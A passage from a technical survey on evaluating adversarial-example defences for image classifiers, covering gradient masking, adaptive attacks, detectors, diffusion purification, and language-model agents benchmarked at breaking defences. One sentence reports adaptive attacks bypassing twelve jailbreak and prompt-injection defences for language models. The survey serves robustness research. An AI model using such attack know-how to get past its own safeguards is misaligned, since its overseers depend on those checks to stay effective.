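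Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, divided the logits by the distillation temperature $T$ again while computing gradients. With two further small changes, the attack made a network trained at $T=100$ output a chosen wrong digit for 96.4% of images, compared with 0.45% for the original attack. Against an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded on only 86% of images and had to change more pixels. These results show no sign that distillation helped, though they don't prove that it made the network weaker, since the attack was adapted to distilled networks.

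In the same month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stopped FGSM. FGSM uses a gradient that distillation may already have reduced to zero, so its failure is weak evidence of robustness. Carlini and Wagner then described, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacks that always succeeded on distilled networks and a transfer attack that also broke them. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel accept that attackers can evade the original method and propose a variant.

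### Warning signs

Most warning signs of gradient masking follow from one rule. Giving an attacker more options can't weaken the best available attack, so if an attack does worse with more options, its search failed to use them.

If a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, that suggests the white-box attack is failing, because a white-box attacker could always run the black-box attack and so should never do worse. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing results image by image, because there should be very few images that only the gradient-free attack breaks. The original paper on thermometer encoding already showed this sign, with the adversarially trained version keeping 80% accuracy under the white-box attack but only 67% when the examples came from another model.

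If an attack with no size limit doesn't reduce accuracy to 0%, the attack is failing, because it could simply replace each image with one from another class. Even an l-infinity budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image the same plain grey, so accuracy on the ten equal classes of CIFAR-10 can't exceed 10% under a working attack. "Defense-GAN: Protecting Classifiers Against Adversarial Attacks Using Generative Models" tested its defence with an attack that had no size limit, yet the attack fooled the strongest version on fewer than 5% of images.

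An attack with many steps should do at least as well as a one-step attack, because it can take the same first step and keep that result if later steps don't improve on it. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck or its later gradients are misleading.

If more iterations keep raising an attack's success rate, the search has not finished, whatever the cause. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that success does not increase. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255, they expect white-box attacks to level off within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they cite one defence that required a million.

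Two related checks are whether random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, and whether a larger budget fails to increase the attack's success.

*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports results without these signs. Its model kept 76.81% accuracy after one PGD step and 44.83% after 40 steps. Accuracy was 70.13% on adversarial examples transferred from another model. As the perturbation budget doubled three times, from 8/255 to 64/255, accuracy fell from 44.83% to 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12%, and it reached 0% at a much larger budget. Sampling 100,000 random points around the images that PGD had failed to break found no adversarial examples. The paper concludes that the method does not mask gradients, but these checks can't establish that. AutoAttack reduced the same model's accuracy to 39.43%, so the 40-step PGD attack had overstated its robustness by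 more than five points.

### Masked gradients without the signs

Any of these signs can be absent even when a defence masks its gradients. In the rounding example, PGD does as badly with a thousand steps as with one, so the search appears to have finished. An unlimited perturbation budget or a transferred example would reveal the problem. Training against FGSM alone can teach a network to produce misleading gradients close to each image. One-step attacks then fail but many-step attacks may succeed, as would be expected without masking. Randomised defences often defeat gradient-free attacks too, so black-box attacks may not do better than white-box ones.

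In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) examine parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add. It was said to show none of the five signs that Athalye and colleagues had listed (the four above without the test of more iterations, plus the two related checks). On 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255, an adversarially trained network without noise kept 50.94% accuracy under ten-step PGD. One version with noise kept 60.60%, almost ten points more. When PGD averaged 25 gradients per step, that version's accuracy fell to 44.50%, six points below the network without noise. The same reversal occurred in all 16 noisy versions tested.

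Partial masking explains why the checks can miss this. The noise weakened PGD but left it stronger than FGSM, which reduced the same noisy network's accuracy only to 71.24%. Comparisons between attacks can therefore come out in the right order even though every gradient attack is too weak. The claim that the defence passes the five checks comes from the defence's original paper, and Popovic and colleagues did not report repeating the checks on their own networks. The counterexample therefore partly depends on that earlier test, although the reversal under EOT does not.

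*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and argues that a checklist reveals little about how a defence has changed the loss. Carlini and colleagues describe their own, longer checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient", because an ineffective defence can pass every item and some of the strongest known defences did not pass them all.

Masking can also arise in established training methods. Talluri cites 2025 work in which Li and colleagues found it under some settings of TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness.

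### Indicators of attack failure

The guidelines of Carlini and colleagues were not enough to prevent flawed tests. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks on thirteen later defences that had also been wrongly evaluated. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues therefore wrote automatic tests, presented in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), that examine how an attack ran as well as whether it succeeded.

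| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at random points within an l2 distance of 0.001 | EOT |
| Silent success | The search found an adversarial example but returned a later, harmless image | Return the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More or larger steps |
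| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute model but not the real defence | A substitute or loss that includes the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | An attack without a budget fails | A different loss |

Silent success is a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of four widely used libraries. The fix for unstable predictions also works on some deterministic models, such as k-winners-take-all. Averaging the loss over small random changes to the image smooths out the jumps, so the attack can follow the general slope.

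The researchers repeated flawed evaluations on 100 test images each and applied the suggested fixes:

| Defence | Original test (%) | Main problems | After the fixes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | Gradients too small to compute | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | Unstable loss, silent successes, unfinished search | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | Unstable loss, silent successes, unfinished search | 0 |
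| Ensemble diversity | 48 | Only ten PGD steps | 0 |
| Deep neural rejection | 75 | Unfinished search that also became stuck | 3 |

The only fix needed to attack ensemble diversity, which trains several networks to disagree with one another, was to run 100 steps instead of ten. Auto-PGD without the fixes still left k-winners-take-all with 28% accuracy and the random transformations with 12%, so diagnosing and fixing a failed attack can lower accuracy more than running a stronger standard attack. None of the indicators triggered for an ordinary network, which had 0% accuracy, or for an adversarially trained one, which had 48%.

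This was a favourable test because the researchers chose most of the defences knowing that their evaluations were wrong. They also applied the indicators to six published robust models whose flaws, if any, were unknown. The unconstrained attack failed on at least two of ten images for every model, and on all ten for one model with a measured accuracy of 90%. Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable but report no lower accuracies for the six models. An attack that gets stuck far from an image can still search well close to it, so an alarm is a reason to try another attack but does not prove that the measured accuracy is wrong. The absence of alarms does not prove robustness either, because the indicators detect only known kinds of failure.

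## Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is one that an evaluator designs for a particular defence, with full knowledge of how it works. Standard pools and automatic checks cover weaknesses that researchers have met before, but a new defence can fail in a new way. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry, describes the attacks that broke thirteen defences, along with the attempts that failed. Earlier papers had usually shown only the final attack, so readers learned that a defence had failed but not how to find the flaw in the next one.

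### From the source code to an attack

The evaluator first reads the paper and the code, which may disagree. Mixup inference, one of the thirteen defences, blends each input with randomly chosen images and averages the model's outputs. According to the main text of the paper, the designers' adaptive attack averages several finished adversarial examples, but according to the appendix it averages gradients at every step, which is much stronger. The code showed that the designers had used the first method. When Tramèr's team used the second, accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the same network's 42.5% without blending.

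The next task is to find the part of the defence that the claim depends on. One defence, a generative classifier, combines three networks, random sampling, four scoring terms per class and a final test that rejects unusual scores. Its designers attacked all these parts at once and could not reduce accuracy to zero, even with an l-infinity budget of 25/255. Tramèr's team found that three of the four terms hardly differed between classes. PGD on the remaining term reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5%, and the final test rejected only about 10% of the resulting examples on CIFAR-10.

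The attack then needs a loss that reaches its best value only when the attack fools the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks* calls such a loss consistent. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect search can end at an image that doesn't fool the defence. For example, asymmetrical adversarial training uses a classifier and one detector per class, but consults only the detector for the predicted class. The designers' attack tried to fool all the detectors together, which is harder than necessary. The new attack targeted each wrong class in turn, raised both the classifier's and the detector's scores for that class, and kept the best result. Accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

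Evaluators can also remove parts of a defence that hinder the attack's search without protecting the model. In a defence based on error-correcting codes, each of several networks answers a yes-or-no question about the class, and the pattern of answers determines the result. To compute the loss, the implementation mapped every answer to the range from 0 to 1, then applied a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm. Rounding errors in these steps made the gradient inaccurate. Removing the unnecessary operations and using a logit difference reduced accuracy from the reported 57% to below 20%, at a budget of 0.031. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts reduced it to below 5%. An attack may search on a simplified copy of the defence, but a success counts only if the image also fools the complete defence.

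The designers' paper reported almost 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where a working attack leaves at most 10%. They missed this clear warning and took the decline in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking.

Tramèr's team began with the simplest attack that might work and added parts only after it failed, because each new part could introduce an error. After each attempt, they examined what the search had done. A test with random noise worked surprisingly well against the generative classifier, and they learned why by submitting unaltered images several times. The model misclassified these images by chance 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resend the same image until the model got it wrong.

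The rules are only guides. The defence EMPIR takes a vote among three networks of different numerical precision, so an attack succeeds if two of them agree on a wrong class. A loss computed on the average of the three networks' probabilities is therefore not consistent, but the researchers tried it first because it was simple. With 100 PGD steps, this attack reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. EMPIR's designers had reported 13.5% at a budget about three times as large.

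### Fooling a classifier and a detector together

A defence with a detector can refuse an input, so an attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a wrong class and the detector accepts the image. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, first against an attacker who did not know about the detector and then against one who knew its weights.

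For several detectors, they turned the two conditions into one. Let $z_1,\dots,z_N$ be the classifier's logits, and let $D(x)$ be positive when the detector judges the image adversarial. The combined model has one additional class for rejected images:

$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases} z_i & \text{for } i\le N,\\ (D(x)+1)\,\max_j z_j & \text{for } i=N+1.\end{cases}$$

If the highest logit is 8 and $D(x)=0.5$, the extra class scores 12, so the combined model rejects the image. With the same logit and $D(x)=-0.5$, the extra class scores 4, so the model chooses the ordinary class. As long as the highest logit is positive, an image that $G$ assigns to a wrong ordinary class has therefore been misclassified by the classifier and missed by the detector. The researchers could run the Carlini-Wagner attack on $G$ as if it were a single classifier.

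The exact form of $G$ matters because the attack uses a single constant, $c$, to balance the size of the change against success. If the loss varies by several orders of magnitude, no value of $c$ works throughout the search. Carlini and Wagner therefore kept $G$ nearly linear.

The table shows five of the detectors. The last two columns give the average l2 change a targeted attack needed without and with the defence.

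| Detector | Dataset | Caught or corrected when the attacker was unaware (%) | Change, undefended | Change, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class trained on adversarial examples | MNIST | 98.5 | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | MNIST | 98 | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Detection network reading inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Variation under random dropout | MNIST | 75 | 2.05 | 3.68 |
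| Blurring before classification | MNIST | 80 | 2.05 | 2.05 |

The first two detectors caught nearly every attack designed without them in mind, but an attacker who knew about them always succeeded with only slightly larger changes. The third detector's 81% detection rate is less impressive than it looks, because it also rejected 28% of ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate when a detector rejects only 1% of ordinary images.

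The dropout detector shows how easily an evaluator can stop too soon. It runs the network 30 times with different parts randomly switched off and rejects the image if the outputs vary too much. When Carlini and Wagner first included this measure in $G$, the detector still caught 60% of their examples. Their attack was at fault, because the detector measures variation in probabilities, which differ by orders of magnitude, so no single value of $c$ suited the whole search.

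They then dropped $G$ and chose $K$ fixed versions of the network, each with different parts switched off. The new loss required every version to give the target class $t$:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} z^{(j)}_i-z^{(j)}_t,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

If all versions predict the same wrong class, the outputs vary little, so the attack needs no separate term for the detector. It succeeded on 98% of images.

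Dropout still made attacks much harder. On MNIST, the changes were almost large enough for people to notice. On CIFAR-10, the average l2 change rose about fivefold to 1.1, which Carlini and Wagner describe as still imperceptible. They consider this the only one of the ten detectors that they did not break completely. A change of 1.1 is more than twice the l2 budget of 0.5 that later became usual, so the detector might have appeared somewhat robust in a test at that budget, although an untargeted attack would probably have needed smaller changes.

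Other detectors relied on differences that had little to do with adversarial examples. One looked for unusual variation in directions where ordinary images hardly vary. This worked on MNIST because the border pixels of real digits are almost always black, and typical attacks make them slightly brighter. An attacker can leave those pixels alone, and on CIFAR-10 the researchers found no detectable difference. Another detector rejected images whose internal features were unlike those of training images in the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples looked more typical by this measure than the original images.

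### Thirteen defences with better tests

*On Adaptive Attacks* reports that almost no designers tested their own defences adaptively in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. The thirteen defences suggest a somewhat lower share, because the study found no explicit adaptive test in four of the papers. Many of the other tests reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it enough to the new one.

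All thirteen defences had passed peer review at a leading conference (ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS). Tramèr's team chose them to illustrate different ideas, so the results don't give a failure rate for the field, but they reported every defence they had chosen. They showed that all thirteen were less robust than claimed, and the designers of twelve confirmed the results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adaptive attacks also bypassed twelve defences for language models, which were meant to stop prompts designed to make a model break its rules or follow an attacker's hidden instructions.

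Successful attacks did not always reduce accuracy to zero. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, kept 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Removing the reconstruction did not strengthen the attack, so the trained network itself seems to be slightly robust. A version that also used adversarial training kept 32%, whereas the same architecture with adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%. This is probably because the attack used during training was too weak against ME-Net, so the network never learned to withstand a strong one.

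### k-winners-take-all and its jumps

In the version of k-winners-take-all that Tramèr's team attacked, each layer kept only the largest tenth of its activations. This makes the output jump, which the designers wanted because the jumps make gradients useless. They tested gradient attacks with 20 to 40 steps. They also tested adversarial examples from an independently trained copy of the network, which they called the strongest black-box attack, but they did not try attacks that query the defended model directly. They reported 50.0% accuracy at 8/255 for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

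The researchers first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the true class's logit lead along a random direction. It stayed almost constant over a short distance, jumped, and stayed constant again. A gradient computed on one flat stretch gives no information about the next jump.

The remedy was to estimate the slope over a wider region. With pairs of random perturbations $\pm\delta_j$ of typical size $\sigma$, the usual estimate is

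$$g=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{L(x+\delta_j)-L(x-\delta_j)}{2\sigma^2}\,\delta_j.$$

If the loss is higher at $x+\delta_j$ than at $x-\delta_j$, the sum moves towards $\delta_j$, whether a slope or a jump caused the difference. The study's main text describes this kind of estimate, but a formula in its appendix averages ordinary gradients, which would miss the jumps.

With 20,000 perturbations per step and 100 steps, the attack reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%. The defence had removed almost all the robustness that adversarial training normally provides. The attack needed about two million evaluations per image, roughly 200 times as many as the full AutoAttack pool.

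RobustBench lists a different k-winners-take-all model, a DenseNet-121 with 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. One run of Auto-PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 7.40%. The difference between 18.50% and 0.16% therefore reflects different models as well as different attacks. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) reports 5.40% accuracy for the ResNet-18 version under AutoAttack. On that model, AutoAttack found most of the failures, and the adaptive attack found nearly all the rest.

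### A detector that expects unusual logits

*The Odds are Odd*, the second example, is a detector with a different weakness. It assumes that adversarial examples react differently to noise than ordinary images do. For the predicted class $y$ and every other class $i$, it compares the lead in logits before and after adding random noise $\eta$:

$$s_i(x)=\big(z_y(x)-z_i(x)\big)-\mathbb E_\eta\big[z_y(x+\eta)-z_i(x+\eta)\big].$$

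The detector rejects the image if the lead shrinks too much for any class. Suppose noise reduces an ordinary image's lead from 8 to 7, so $s_i=1$. PGD keeps raising the wrong class's score and might produce a lead of 30, which noise reduces to 15. A minimum-norm attack stops just across the boundary, with a lead of perhaps 0.1, and noise moves the image back to the original class, changing the lead to −4. The leads shrink by 15 and 4.1, so a threshold of 3 catches both attacks, the first because the image is too confident and the second because it is too close to the boundary.

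The designers had used EOT to average PGD's gradients over the noise, but their loss still rewarded ever greater confidence, so the attack kept producing images with an unusually large lead. They reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

Tramèr's team instead aimed for an ordinary lead. They picked a real image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to make the altered image's logits match those of $x_t$:

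$$\min_{x'}\ \|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

The attack makes the classifier give the wrong class as confidently as it would classify a normal image. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples, or 10% in a version with ten sources of noise. Applying expectation over transformation (EOT) to the attack's loss made the logits look normal under noise too. The detector then caught none of the adversarial examples, although it still rejected some ordinary images.

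Matching a real image in this way also worked against the generative classifier. Any test that depends only on the matched values will give similar results for the altered image and the real one, so the attacker does not need a separate loss term for each test.

### A search that ended too early

Ensemble diversity, the third example, trains several networks to disagree in their scores for the wrong classes. This design leaves the gradients usable, so an ordinary attack should work. The designers ran many attacks, but three of the main ones were closely related to PGD and used only ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. The steps therefore added up to exactly the budget, instead of the usual 2.5 times the budget.

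Two results looked suspicious. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble scored 30.4%, above the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained model. PGD did worse than a nearly identical version without a random start. Tramèr's team suspected that the searches had not finished, and changed one setting at a time at a budget of 0.01.

| Attack | Remaining accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Designers' attack | 48 |
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
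| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| Three runs per image | 7 |
| Brendel-Bethge attack on the remaining images | 5 |
| Repeated Brendel-Bethge attacks | 0 |

More than 250 steps brought no further gain, so the researchers switched to the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies and follows the boundary between classes back towards the original. This attack was not available when the designers published their defence, but 41 of the 48 points came from settings they could have changed in their own code.

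### Can a test that needs an expert be a standard?

The result of an adaptive attack depends on who designs it and how long they try. If two teams attack two defences and each measures 40% accuracy, one defence may have faced a weaker attack. This makes it hard to rank defences by such results, and an attack designer who doesn't try hard will report high robustness.

*On Adaptive Attacks* accepts the need for expertise and argues that no automatic tool can replace it, because for any given attack somebody can build a weak defence that stops exactly that attack. AutoAttack's developers had tested four of the same defences, and on two of them AutoAttack succeeded only partly while the adaptive attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to many of the thirteen defences, such as detectors.

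One response is to restrict which defences a benchmark admits, as Croce and colleagues do by excluding randomised defences, among others, from their leaderboard, RobustBench. Its entries suggest that a standard pool of attacks is usually enough for the defences that remain. Of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models in its l-infinity ranking, only four have a best known attack that lowers accuracy by over one percentage point more than AutoAttack does. Two of these use MeanSparse and one is the k-winners-take-all model. The fourth adds a neural differential equation, a layer that computes its output by following an equation over time, to an existing robust network. This model's accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack. Adding adversarial examples made on the original network reduced this to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%.

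All four models contain an unusual component. Restricting admission therefore makes scores easier to compare, but it does not establish how to test the excluded defences. It also does not show that the other 94 figures are exact, since researchers may not have attacked all of those models by other means.

Another response is to automate part of the expert's work. Yao and colleagues observed that successful adaptive attacks mostly combine existing parts. Their program, A³, chooses attacks, their settings, loss functions, and changes to the network used in the search. It can delete a layer or use BPDA to replace the layer's gradient. It first uses Auto-PGD to find a useful change to the network. It then tries 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images, and repeats this until one combination remains. The next round searches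 for an attack that works on the images on which the first attack failed. The result is usually a sequence of three attacks.

The researchers compared A³ with AutoAttack on 24 defences, adding BPDA to AutoAttack where needed. They report that A³ succeeded on 3.0% to 50.8% more images than AutoAttack on ten of the defences. On five leading adversarially trained models, the two methods differed by less than 0.1 points.

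The figure of ten is somewhat generous. One of the ten is a k-winners-take-all model at a budget of 4/255, where AutoAttack measured 64.91% accuracy and A³ measured 63.56%. Accuracy fell to 17.70% only after the researchers raised the time limit to 30 seconds per image for each attack, which increased A³'s total running time from 100 to 2,280 minutes, compared with 157 minutes for AutoAttack. The improvement may therefore come partly from more computation.

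Yao and colleagues also compared A³ with attacks that people had designed:

| Defence | AutoAttack (%) | A³ (%) | Attack designed by hand (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64 | 26.87 | 31.6 |
| k-winners-take-all, ResNet-18 | 5.40 | 2.31 | 0.16 |
| Detector by Hu and colleagues | 6.25 | 3.07 | 0 |

For the first detector, A³ used eight attacks instead of three and beat the designers' own adaptive test. For k-winners-take-all, the researchers had removed the successful kind of attack from A³'s list to see whether it would find another. In the last case, A³ chose a fairly weak version of PGD, which worked because it did not produce the overconfident predictions that the detector looks for. When known parts are enough to break a defence, automation goes further than *On Adaptive Attacks* suggests. But Yao and colleagues expect experts to remain necessary for inventing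 new kinds of attack, which A³ can't do.

### Language models as evaluators

A language model can read a defence's code and write a new attack, so it is not limited to a fixed list of attack components. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well such models break defences against adversarial examples without human help. An earlier version of the paper (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's design. The benchmark has 51 defence implementations from real research code and 24 from a course on evaluating robustness, which were written to be easy to analyse.

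The language model receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and an l-infinity budget, and can write and run programs. Carlini and Rando's team divided the task into four stages. The model first makes the defence run on an image and return class probabilities, then makes the computation differentiable, tries a single gradient step, and extends this to an attack with many steps. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy under attack falls below half its accuracy on unperturbed images.

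In the final version, published in July 2025, the strongest combination of agents (language models working with these tools) broke 87% of the course defences but only 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 did only slightly better than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the course defences (79% against 75%), but it broke more than twice as many of the real ones (30% against 13%). Testing only on the course defences would therefore have missed most of the difference between the two models.

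Part of the difficulty is ordinary programming. In the earlier version's experiments, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated release of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that the release did not have. The figures date from mid-2025, and newer language models may do much better.

The highest possible score is also unknown, because the benchmark counts a robust defence as a failure of the attacker. A model with Bunzel's RobustBench averages, 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy, would count as broken only if an attack reduced its accuracy below 43.7%. If its measured robustness is close to the truth, even a perfect attacker would fail. This probably affects a minority of the benchmark's defences, since only a few are variants of adversarial training. Published attacks exist for some of the others, and a language model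 may have been trained on them. However, giving the models the relevant attack paper did not noticeably improve their results in the earlier experiments.

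## Defences that act when the input arrives

An ordinary classifier applies the same fixed calculation to every image. A test-time defence runs extra computation on each image before or during classification. Some defences purify the image, some change it at random, and some run an optimisation that adjusts the image or the network. Developers can often add one to an existing classifier without adversarial training.

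RobustBench excludes defences that are random or that optimise during classification, because its standard attacks may not measure their robustness accurately. Most evidence about these defences therefore comes from separate studies, which have often found them much less robust than their designers reported.

### Slow, memory-hungry and random computations

An attack runs the whole defence at every step, so a slow defence also makes a thorough test slow. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Croce, Gowal and colleagues measured one defence that took 518 times as long as the classifier alone. Against this defence, AutoAttack's full 9,727 passes for one image would take about as long as five million passes through the classifier alone.

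Computing exact gradients can also take too much memory. To compute a gradient through 100 purification steps, a program normally stores the network's internal values at every step, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Many evaluators have used BPDA instead. If the defence is random, they also have to compute many gradients at each attack step for EOT. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier automatic attacks on diffusion purification to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness.

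### Nine defences that optimise at test time

Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine test-time defences on CIFAR-10, using l-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255 unless noted. The table compares each defence with its "static" model, which is the same classifier without the defence.

| Defence | Time compared with static model | Claimed (%) | Static model (%) | With the defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
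| SODEF, a layer that follows a differential equation | 2× | 57.76 | 53.9 | 52.2 |
| Closed-loop control of inner activations (budget 2/255) | 59× | 50 | 0.0 | 5.6 |
| Hedge defence | 46× | 65.70 | 63.0 | 61.0 |
| Anti-adversary | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Self-supervised purification | 518× | 51.02 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| Purification with a learned objective | 4× | 65.07 | 7.7 | 12.6 |
| AID-purifier | 40× | 52.65 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
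| Reversal with a contrastive objective | 407× | 63.83 | 59.4 | 58.4 |
| ADP, purification with an energy-based model | 176× | 69.71 | 0.0 | 33.7 |

All nine papers overestimated robustness. Four defences scored below their own static models, but some of these differences are only one or two points, and most of the tests used 1,000 images. The differences are therefore weak evidence that the defences do harm, but the claimed gains are clearly absent. ADP did improve robustness, raising an ordinary classifier from 0% to 33.7%, but this gain is much smaller than claimed and well below what adversarial training achieves.

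The anti-adversary defence alters each image to make the classifier more confident in the class it already predicts. This leaves the boundary between classes in place, apart from rare numerical errors, but raises measured robustness because it flattens the loss so much that attacks using gradients or probabilities get little information. Under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence. Adversarial examples made on the classifier without the defence reduced accuracy to 63.7% in both cases.

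Other errors came from the attack software. SODEF's designers had run AutoAttack on the static model and then classified the resulting images with SODEF. When AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the original by default. It failed against the static model on about 54% of images, so more than half of the supposedly adversarial images were unaltered. In a repeat of this test, SODEF's accuracy was 60.9%. It fell to 52.2% when Croce's team instead used the altered version of each image with the highest loss, even if that version had not fooled the static model.

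The attack on self-supervised purification improved mainly by averaging the gradients at all the intermediate images the purifier produces, instead of using only the gradient at the last one. Together with 1,000 steps of Auto-PGD, this reduced accuracy to 3.7%. The attacks all combined known techniques, but the best combination differed between defences.

### How DiffPure purifies an image

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images. It can generate new pictures by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used such a model as a defence called DiffPure. For an input $x_a$, which may contain a perturbation, it works as follows:

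1. Choose a noise level $t^*$ between 0 (no noise) and 1 (pure noise). For l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, the researchers used 0.1.
2. Shrink the image slightly and add random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon.$$

3. Remove the noise in small steps of size $h$, moving from $t^*$ back to 0. Each step is

$$x\leftarrow x+\beta(t)\Big(\tfrac12x+s(x,t)\Big)h+\sqrt{\beta(t)\,h}\;z,$$

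where $\beta(t)$ is the noise rate, $s(x,t)$ is the network's estimate of the direction in which images become more probable, and $z$ is fresh random noise.

4. Pass the result to an ordinary classifier.

With a common noise schedule, $\alpha(0.1)$ is about 0.90, so pixel values shrink by 5% and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, which doubles the budget of 8/255 to 0.063. The noise's standard deviation is therefore about five times the largest permitted change, and the noise is meant to mask the perturbation while preserving the main shapes.

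Nie and colleagues support this with two theorems. They first show that the distributions of clean and adversarial images become more alike as noise increases. They then bound the l2 distance between the clean image and the purified one by the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with $t^*$. Together the theorems explain why $t^*$ should be neither too small nor too large, but they do not prove robustness. The first theorem concerns whole distributions, which still differ at any moderate noise level. The bound in the second is smallest at $t^*=0$, where DiffPure leaves the input unchanged.

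The case for DiffPure thus depended on experiments. To compute gradients without storing every step, the researchers used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation that runs the denoising in reverse and recalculates the intermediate images. On the CIFAR-10 test set, DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 had 89.02% clean accuracy. The researchers ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on only 512 of the images, and DiffPure's accuracy on these was 70.64%. The best adversarially trained model with that architecture and no extra data had 65.24%.

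In the same paper, the researchers replaced random denoising with a deterministic version of the process. Clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell to 39.86%. They concluded that randomness makes the defence stronger, though in hindsight it could also have made their attack weaker.

### Better gradients

The adjoint method is exact in theory, but errors from its numerical solver can make the gradient inaccurate. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, therefore computed gradients by ordinary backpropagation. When this needed too much memory, they attacked a surrogate that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, then tested the resulting images on the full defence. Their PGD attack used 200 steps and averaged over 20 random draws. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255.

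| Defence | Earlier gradient | Accuracy with it (%) | Accuracy with direct gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.38 | 46.84 |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.91 | 33.48 |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.18 | 0.00 |
| SODEF | Adjoint | 57.76 | 49.28 |

GDMP, another diffusion purifier, keeps its output close to the input image. DISCO is a different type of purifier. The result for ADP almost exactly matches the 33.7% that Croce's team had found. SODEF now scored about four points below its static model.

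Even with the better gradients, AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy, nearly 17 points more than PGD with EOT did. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with EOT for these defences, and direct gradients wherever memory allows. Their results did not overturn the claim for an l2 budget of 0.5, where DiffPure kept 79.45% accuracy, in line with the 78.58% its designers had reported.

Gradient checkpointing removes the need for a surrogate. The program stores only some intermediate results and recalculates the others when needed, which saves memory but takes more time. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used it to compute exact gradients and also found DiffPure and GDMP less robust than their designers had claimed. With the same technique, *ADBM* (2024) measured 45.83% robust accuracy for DiffPure with 100 denoising steps, close to Lee and Kim's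 figure, and 41.21% with a different sampler, DDIM.

### One try or ten

A randomised defence may classify the same image correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. If it is right with probability $p$ on each independent try, it is right on all $M$ tries with probability $p^M$. A defence that is right 80% of the time is right on all ten tries with probability $0.8^{10}\approx 0.107$, or about 11%. When an attacker needs only one success, as with a face-recognition login, $p^M$ is the relevant measure of robustness.

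For a whole test set, the chance usually differs between images. If image $i$ has probability $p_i$, then

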